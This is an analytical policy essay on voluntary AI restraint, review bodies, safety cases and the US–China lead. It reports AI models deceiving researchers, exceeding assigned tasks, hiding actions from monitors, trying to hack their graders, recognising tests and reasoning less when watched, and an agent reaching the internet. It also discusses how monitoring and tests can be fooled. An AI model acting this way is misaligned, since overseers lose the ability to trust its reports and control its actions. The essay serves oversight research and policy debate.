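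This pause was short, but it was broader than the August one, and OpenAI used it to find and fix specific faults. Outsiders still can't confirm that the repairs were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

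In late September OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company therefore released a new Astra model 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

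Caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest here. The company said GPT-6.1 was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done, and a business customer would not want an agent with those faults. Zuckerberg's argument that the market punishes unsafe products therefore fits this case fairly well. It does not fit the training pauses, because customers had no access to the systems concerned.

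### Boards, ethics teams and resignations

In all these cases a company's executives decided to hold back. When staff or directors wanted restraint and the executives did not, the company has usually not held back.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their biases and energy use, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment in December. Google described this as accepting her resignation, while Gebru says the company fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, the senior manager who had supported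 them, resigned that spring.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021 even though Google had refused permission to publish its criticism. Allowing publication would have been a much smaller sacrifice for Google than pausing development, so the dismissals are stronger evidence against relying on ethics staff than a dispute over an expensive product would have been.

Axon's ethics board had somewhat more effect. A majority of the board advised the company against even a limited police trial of Taser drones. Shortly afterwards, in 2022, Axon announced a plan to put the drones in schools, then suspended the project as nine board members resigned. The members helped to stop a product, but only by resigning publicly, which they could not do again. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon later appointed a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

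OpenAI's board had much more formal power. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

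The directors never claimed that they dismissed the chief executive because of a dangerous model. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded in 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows that directors with clear legal authority can lose when employees and investors side with the chief executive, though it does not show that investors overruled a safety decision. A board that tried to impose a long pause might face the same opposition.

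In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that week, ten months after announcing it, and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune reported that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

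Companies have closed other teams with less publicity. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team during layoffs in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules on responsible AI. OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for highly capable AI in October 2024, and its mission alignment team in February 2026. A reorganisation can move a team's work elsewhere rather than end it, but staff who are reassigned every year or two have little power to object to a launch.

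Some people who lose confidence in their employer resign. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Each such resignation informs the public but leaves the company with one fewer person who would object. Because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign these agreements, the public record probably leaves out some disputes.

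### What ethics staff told researchers

Dismissals make news because they are unusual, so interviews give a better picture of ordinary work. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents. The most common pattern was for companies to act on ethical problems after outside pressure, such as press coverage. They often did not reward the employees who had raised the problems earlier.

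For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues at Stanford interviewed about 25 people responsible for AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on. As a result, people took considerable personal risks when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

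Staff without ethics in their job title face this difficulty too. For *It's About Power*, also from 2023, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people who had experienced ethical concerns about their work. Even engineers in good positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, because they feared for their jobs or because their employer's incentives conflicted with addressing those concerns.

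These studies are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Most of the interviews covered problems such as bias and privacy, and took place before the frontier developers set up their current safety teams. Safety researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI probably have more influence, since they work on a problem that their chief executives publicly call urgent. Still, the findings fit the events of 2026. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June, but the company stopped the work only after the break-in, and it had to admit the problem publicly.

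### What the kept restraints have in common

| Restraint | Who wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on training, 2023 | Outside signatories | No developer announced a pause |
| Promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, 2023 | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Reversed within five days |
| Computing power for the Superalignment team, 2023 | Safety researchers, with executives' agreement | Team dissolved after ten months |
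| Delay to broad access to Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic's executives | Kept for about four months |
| Halt to access to two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US government | Kept for 19 days |
| Pause in reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Kept for two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Pause in training top models, September 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Kept for 11 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Kept, but a successor came out in November |

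An incident explains OpenAI's two training pauses, but not the delay to Mythos or Anthropic's current delay to pretraining. Incidents seem to help most when a company has already missed less obvious warnings. A system that relies on them will act too late if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

Every training pause that a developer has completed lasted weeks, while the open-ended promise and the four-year commitment both failed. No developer has tried a long pause, so this record doesn't show that long pauses always fail. Companies may choose short pauses because a few weeks is enough to repair a particular fault, or because they cannot afford longer ones.

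The sacrifices were modest compared with the gap between competitors. If two American developers are 90 days apart, an 11-day pause shortens the leader's advantage by at most an eighth. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the two leading companies when they held back, and a leading company can lose some of its lead and still be ahead. Anthropic makes this distinction explicit in version 3.0 of its policy, where it promises less when it is not clearly ahead.

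A legal duty has worked quickly where it existed. Anthropic cut off access to two models when export controls required it in June 2026, whatever the cost to its business. Other duties are less specific. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's decisions about testing, supervising and restarting its agents fall under the safety commitments it gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured. If so, officials could ask why the company restarted its evaluations as it did. But the commitments did not prevent the break-in, and OpenAI itself decided when to resume training.

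No group of AI developers has kept a shared halt, so the closest evidence comes from biology. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Few laboratories could do these experiments, just as few developers can do frontier AI research. Unlike frontier developers, though, many of the laboratories depended on the same funders, and none stood to lose billions of dollars by waiting.

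The restraints in the table divide most clearly into those that executives chose and those that others tried to impose on them. Executives have stopped training, withheld a profitable model and cancelled a release. Directors, researchers and outside signatories who wanted something the executives did not almost always lost, unless the law supported them. This supports Amodei's claim that a company can choose to go first. It also means that restraint depends on a few people who can change their minds, as Anthropic's executives did about the company's promise to pause.

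### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a company continuing a long pause after a competitor had released a clearly better model or taken many of its customers. The company would have to state in advance what it was stopping and what would let it resume, and an outsider would have to confirm both. If the company still waited until its own conditions were met, the case for trusting voluntary restraint would be much stronger. Six months would be a hard test, because that is longer than the usual gap between American developers.

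Anthropic's delay could become a smaller version of this test in January 2027, when the company must decide whether to extend it. Anthropic now has public shareholders, whom it had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It also faces large bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that its agreements for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. Extending the delay after a rival had overtaken it would be strong evidence that the company meant what it said. A start on schedule would be hard to interpret, because either the work was finished or the pressure was too great. METR's embedded evaluators could distinguish between the two if Anthropic let them report on the state of that work.

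Records of internal disputes would also help show whether companies hold back. Nobody outside a frontier developer knows how often its staff have recommended a stop or how often managers agreed. Both numbers are needed, because accepting ten recommendations out of twelve is very different from accepting ten out of two hundred. If developers published them each year, readers could also see whether managers accepted a smaller share when a competitor released a better model.

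A single developer that kept to a costly six-month pause would prove that voluntary restraint is possible. Showing that a law is unnecessary would also require its competitors to pause, including those that have so far made the fewest promises.

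## Whether reviewers can judge dangerous research in time

A review body that can refuse permission takes the decision away from executives who might change their minds. Its value depends on whether reviewers can tell dangerous work from safe work before the researchers finish it. Biology and medicine have about fifty years of experience with such bodies, while AI has only a few years.

### Recombinant DNA

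In July 1974, a group of biologists postponed certain types of DNA experiments. They asked colleagues not to give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and not to join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Nobody knew how dangerous these experiments were, but a researcher could tell from the plan whether an experiment was one of these types.

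At Asilomar in February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, replaced the halt with safety rules that depended on an experiment's estimated risk. Greater risk required a more secure laboratory, and riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had already created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which turned these rules into detailed guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976.

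The committee could only advise NIH's director. The rules had force only through NIH's grants, and companies without grants followed them voluntarily.

Approval was slow even for small steps. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the committee had endorsed but NIH's director had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, while other groups were racing to clone the same gene. The director certified the original plasmid in July, about half a year after the committee endorsed it.

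NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, because studies of the bacteria found no unusual hazard. The case shows that reviewers can begin with strict rules and loosen them as evidence arrives, but the danger turned out to be small, so we cannot tell whether the committee would have recognised a large one. Biologists also had an advantage over AI researchers, since they could test directly whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory without the risk that it would behave differently during the test, as AI models sometimes do.

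The committee later reviewed gene therapy, where it depended on researchers to report what went wrong. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked for records from researchers who used similar viruses and received 691 reports of serious adverse events. The researchers had submitted only 39 of these within the time the rules required.

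### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, sometimes including spreading more easily. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the pause had halted 21 projects and NIH had later made exceptions for ten. The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017, while advisers assessed the risks and officials wrote a new procedure.

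Under that procedure, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review any proposal for research that researchers could reasonably expect to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. The department did not publish the names of the panel's members, and the public did not learn that two influenza projects had been approved until the journal *Science* reported it in February 2019.

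The panel saw so few projects because NIH staff decided which ones to send. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the standard they applied for leaving too much to individual judgement. That month, the health department's inspector general reported on an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH staff had decided that the research did not need the panel's review. They required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original, but its progress report for the final year arrived almost two years late.

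The policy has been unsettled since 2025. In 2024, the White House prepared a broader system, under which researchers and their institutions would identify risky work themselves. On 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer, according to *Nature*. The replacement was due in September but had not appeared by late 2025.

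Both problems could recur in AI. If developers decide which models are close enough to a capability threshold to need review, reviewers may see very few models. If officials impose a general halt before defining the danger, it will stop harmless work and may last for years. Embedded evaluators would help with the first problem, because they could refer a model for review even if the company preferred not to.

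### Britain's embryo licences

In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers not keep human embryos alive for more than 14 days. Parliament put this limit into law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has licensed embryo research since 1991. Research on human embryos without a licence is a crime, so the authority's power does not depend on grants.

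The authority still judges each project, but it does not have to decide how much harm a fifteenth day would cause. An inspector can check the limit with only a calendar and the laboratory's records. There can also be time for public debate over a new technique during licensing. In September 2015 the biologist Kathy Niakan was seeking permission to edit the genes of human embryos, and the authority announced its approval on 1 February 2016. The work could not begin until a research ethics committee had also approved it.

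For 25 years the limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped. Scientists then began to argue for a longer limit, and in November 2024 the authority supported an extension to 28 days, which would need a new law. Since 2023 researchers have also used stem cells to make structures that resemble embryos but do not clearly fall within the legal definition. British scientists adopted a voluntary code for these in 2024.

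Britain's 14-day rule for embryo research supports fixed limits, such as a waiting period for new AI models, because officials can check a date more easily than a prediction. But the rule has constrained research for only about ten years, and no one stood to lose a market worth billions of dollars by obeying it.

### How far ethics committees disagree

Sahoo and colleagues count medical review boards among the institutions that have successfully constrained dangerous research. These boards can stop a study, but two boards reviewing the same study might not both stop it.

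In *Consistency in Decision Making by Research Ethics Committees* (2006), Emma Angell and colleagues had three British committees separately review each of 18 applications. The committees agreed on 11 and disagreed on seven. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the committees agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The committees scored 0.286. If chance alone made two committees agree half the time, a kappa of 0.286 would mean that they agreed about 64 percent of the time. With only 18 applications, the true value could be much higher or close to zero.

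American evidence is similar. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published a study in which they sent three deliberately flawed research plans to university ethics boards. The 22 boards that took part applied their standards inconsistently, both from board to board and from plan to plan. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), by Lee Green and colleagues, describes seeking approval for a single low-risk study at 43 veterans' hospitals. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286.

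Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin argued in *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement* (2004) that disagreement between committees isn't always a fault, because reasonable committees can weigh the same considerations differently. This is a fair defence of disagreement about how much risk a well-informed volunteer may accept. It is much weaker when reviewers disagree about whether a group of agents can escape from a data centre, because that question has a right answer.

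A single national body for AI would avoid 43 separate reviews, but its judgement would be no more reliable, and nobody would see how another panel would have decided. Congress could check the body's consistency cheaply by having a second panel review a random tenth of the cases and publishing how often the two agreed.

### Stanford's experiment with AI research

University ethics boards rarely examine AI research. They protect the people who take part in a study, and US regulations tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces. Stanford University therefore created a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*.

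The panel had influence because a Stanford institute that funded AI research would not release a grant until the applicants had completed the review. Applicants submitted a short statement with their proposal that described the project's main risks to society, principles for reducing them and how the research design followed those principles. The institute first chose proposals on scientific merit, and then the panel, drawn from nine fields including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy, read them. The panel could ask for changes, suggest collaborators or meet the researchers before making a recommendation.

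In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large proposals and on 29 percent of the small ones. Its most common concerns about the small proposals were possible harm to minority groups, the need to include the people affected, military or other harmful uses, and whether the data represented everyone. In later surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Many wanted more guidance on how to think about such risks.

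These answers come from researchers who had received funding and might need more, and they show how the researchers felt about the review, not whether it prevented harm. The result is still encouraging about timing, because researchers changed their designs as a result of the panel reaching them before they had collected data or built anything. Conferences that require an ethics statement receive it after the work is done.

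The panel could recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but it had no veto because the institute wanted to keep the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues say the aim was to work with researchers to reduce harm rather than remove all risk. Frontier developers could use a similar review at the planning stage, requiring a team to complete it before receiving chips for a large experiment. A panel of professors would be good at asking who might be harmed, but it would need security specialists to tell whether an agent could get out of its test environment.

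### What tests can show

Reviewers of a finished model depend heavily on tests. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test of ability, the score shows only that the model is at least as capable as the test can measure. Harder tasks take longer to write and check, and for the longest ones testers need an experienced person to show how long the work takes. Testers are therefore least certain about the newest models, the ones a review body would most need to judge.

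Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a model has a probability *p* of breaking out in any one run, the chance that *n* runs pass without a breakout is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. If testers run a model 3,000 times and it never breaks out, they can be 95 percent confident only that it breaks out in fewer than one in 1,000 runs. A company that used the model for 100,000 runs a week could have an average of up to 100 breakouts a week. The calculation also assumes that test runs are a fair sample of ordinary use.

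That assumption fails if the model can recognise a test. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could do so about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

A small calculation shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model would misbehave whenever it could get away with it. Such a model would recognise half of its tests and pass them, and fail the others, while a well-behaved model would always pass. After one pass, the chance that the model is the bad kind falls only to

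(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11 percent.

If a model recognises tests at random, five passes in a row reduce the chance to below 1 percent. But if it always recognises the same kinds of test, repeating those kinds adds no information.

Models also cheat by finding ways to score well without doing the task. In July, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program that graded them. If the program that rewards a model during training also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out rather than stop cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to block a run when the rate gets too high.

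A bad test result is much more informative than a good one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed more deception than in GPT-6 Astra, according to an interview with its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model hiding its faults would have no reason to fail in this way. Comparing a model with its predecessor also means reviewers don't have to say exactly how much deception is too much.

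Reviewers do better if they can look inside a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams who had not been told the aim then had three days to investigate. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the one that could only send the model questions did not. The experiment used one deliberate fault in a model much weaker than today's, but it is a practical reason to let reviewers see more than a model's answers.

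### Time to check and time to build

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the assessors are good choices but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. For instance, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

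Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining safeguards, that strong tests cannot provoke models into doing so, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Over a similar period, OpenAI released two Astra models and cancelled a third.

| Review or development work | Time |
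|---|---|
| Guidelines for recombinant DNA after Asilomar | 16 months |
| Replacement for the US gain-of-function funding pause | 38 months |
| Approval of one low-risk study at 43 veterans' hospitals | Median of 286 days |
| British licence to edit genes in embryos | More than 4 months |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months |
| From GPT-6 Astra's release to GPT-6.2 Astra's | About 2.5 months |

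Apollo is examining how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, not approving a particular one, so its findings may still apply to the next model. Reviewers can similarly save time by checking only what has changed since they last examined a developer's sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running agents. This saves less time when the new model is capable enough to defeat the old protections, as OpenAI's agents did.

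More reviewers would help only up to a point. Ten teams can examine ten models at once, but some parts of a review take a fixed time, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of internal use. Reviewers could use AI models to search records faster, but they would have to trust those models too. The other solution is for the developer to wait, so requiring thorough review also slows development, which some people may see as an advantage. A review body with a 60-day deadline would have to decide before a team like Apollo's had finished half its work.

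### The dispute over safety cases

Many industries already use safety cases. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI companies and regulators use them too, but acknowledged that more work was needed before they could inform decisions.

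*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer could argue that it can be trusted not to cause harm. If models become much more powerful, the developer could rely on the judgement of AI advisers that people have already shown to be reliable.

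OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because it is incapable of serious cyberattacks, since it has placed the model at its Critical level. It is also hard to show that a model can be trusted if it recognises tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it relies heavily on security and sandboxes during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. One mistake can undermine this argument from safeguards, as shown by the configuration error that let a research model reach the internet in September.

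On 28 September, eight days after that error, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

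The documentation, called a safety case, would have to show how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI planned to review it. Someone outside the group that wrote the case would write a dissent looking for flaws in it, which the training team would have to answer. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could stop the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time. The company's Safety and Security Committee could read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check it.

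The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or release. By 18 November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It said these requirements slowed its releases. thezvi doubts the plan is sufficient but thinks carrying it out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

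The opposing argument comes from the AI Futures Project, which prefers simpler limits on research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a scheme in which a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development until it has answered any concerns they raise. He imagines a magic box that could show with certainty whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with that box, he argues, a foreign government could steal and use a developer's discoveries. A plan to stop just before the danger also leaves no room for error if stopping takes longer than expected.

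Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on contested judgements while companies, investors and governments pressed them to approve. He expects companies to continue dangerous work with official approval. Vague standards would also let auditors favour one company over another or delay a safe model too long. If every test of a model on risky tasks triggered a review, companies would also have a reason to test less.

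Part of this criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's version, which requires the safety case before training continues and covers containment. But it is weaker on the point that matters most to Westover, because the company's own executives decide whether the case is good enough. Outside auditors can check the evidence but have no veto. A law could keep the early deadline but give the decision to an outside body.

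Older safety cases show that his worry about paperwork is justified. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had been a paper exercise that assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record. The manufacturer had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and the independent adviser had endorsed the work without reading the reports. Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

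These failures happened in industries with decades of accident records and settled engineering methods, which AI lacks. But the aircraft industry did not decide to give up safety reviews. A documented safety case let Haddon-Cave identify exactly which hazard people had missed and who had missed it.

Westover would rather start with rules that need little judgement, such as a six-month wait before developers may use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power they use for that research. These rules would give reviewers time to improve, but officials would eventually have to decide whether a model is safe. In the longer term, he wants to develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely, and someone will have to judge when they do.

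The rest of his group does not reject review altogether. Lifland thinks any decision to block a model will involve contested judgements, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models because he thinks it would weigh the public interest better than the companies would. He also supports compulsory risk assessments. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about which measure should be the main restraint on development.

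OpenAI has since tried to make its triggers easier to measure. Reviewers could use the capability thresholds in its November proposal on superintelligence to decide when to look, but not to judge what they find. The trigger itself is also hard to check at present. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

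### What would settle it

Developers could repeat the hidden-aim experiment with current models and the people who would serve as reviewers. A developer could prepare 20 models, give ten of them a deliberate fault, such as a habit of hiding actions from monitoring, and write a safety case for each of the 20. Several panels would each review all 20 without knowing which were faulty. The developer would then measure how many faults each panel caught, how many sound models it rejected, how long it took and how often the panels agreed. A panel that approved every model would be right 50 percent of the time, so a score close to that would support Westover.

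Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so reviewers could also forecast how real models will behave, for example the chance that an agent reaches the internet without permission within 90 days. The forecasts could be compared with what happened and with the developer's own forecasts. Catastrophes are too rare to score this way, but minor escapes and false reports by agents were frequent enough in 2026. If reviewers predicted them no better than a fixed guess based on the previous model, a safety case would add little to a rule based on dates or chips.

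Old decisions are a third source of evidence, if the reviewers don't know the outcome. OpenAI's alert of 27 June is too well known, but developers have records of many smaller alarms. A panel could review only what staff knew when each alarm came in, then say whether it would have stopped the work. If panels stopped most of the runs that later went wrong and only a few of the others, Congress would have a good reason to give such a body a veto. The panels would also have to decide faster than a developer can build its next model, which took about ten weeks for OpenAI's latest Astra models.

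## How long one country can slow down before rivals catch up

Outside reviewers who need four months to study how a company trains its models will get that time only if the company waits. How long the United States could make its developers wait without an international agreement depends on its lead over China, how fast Chinese developers advance in the meantime, and how much time safety researchers need.

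### Estimates of the American lead

Most estimates measure how long ago an American model reached a Chinese model's current score. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report from December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka does the same for open-weight models, which anyone can download. NDTV reports a similar comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. In a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire described a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot.

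| Estimate | Date | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, by public release | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| US and British governments | Summer 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, on cyber capabilities | About 6 months |
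| ChinaTalk | Late 2026 | Epoch AI's average, adjusted for unreleased American models | About 9 months |
| Amodei | 30 November 2026 | His own judgement | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on the day of release | 2 to 6 months |

Some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Epoch AI counts from public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average.

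The estimated lead also depends on the date of measurement, because new models come out at intervals. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the same comparison gave 93 days, although neither model had changed. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore make the lead look small.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but about six months behind in the governments' assessment of cyber capabilities. Raschka's list also includes American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, so it does not measure China alone.

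Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These percentages are compatible with a gap of several months. On Raschka's index, the best open-weight model was 8 percent below the best closed one in early December, a lag of about three months.

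The lead that matters for a slowdown is the time China would need to reach the present American level, which may differ from the time since America was at the Chinese level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. If American developers made the last six months of progress quickly because their own AI models helped, a Chinese developer with weaker models might need a year to make the same progress. On the other hand, copying a known result is usually easier than finding it. The forward-looking gap is a forecast. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

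### What a lead can buy

Suppose that normal pace means one month of progress per month. The leader starts *L* months ahead and slows to a share *s* of normal pace, while the rival moves at a share *f*. The gap closes by *f* − *s* months every month, so the rival catches up after

*L* / (*f* − *s*) months.

During that time the leader progresses at *s* instead of 1, so it has delayed the frontier by

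(1 − *s*)*L* / (*f* − *s*) months.

The table applies these formulas to a lead of eight months. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Rival catches up after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full halt) | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 32 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | About 27 months | About 13 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | About 11 months | About 6 months |

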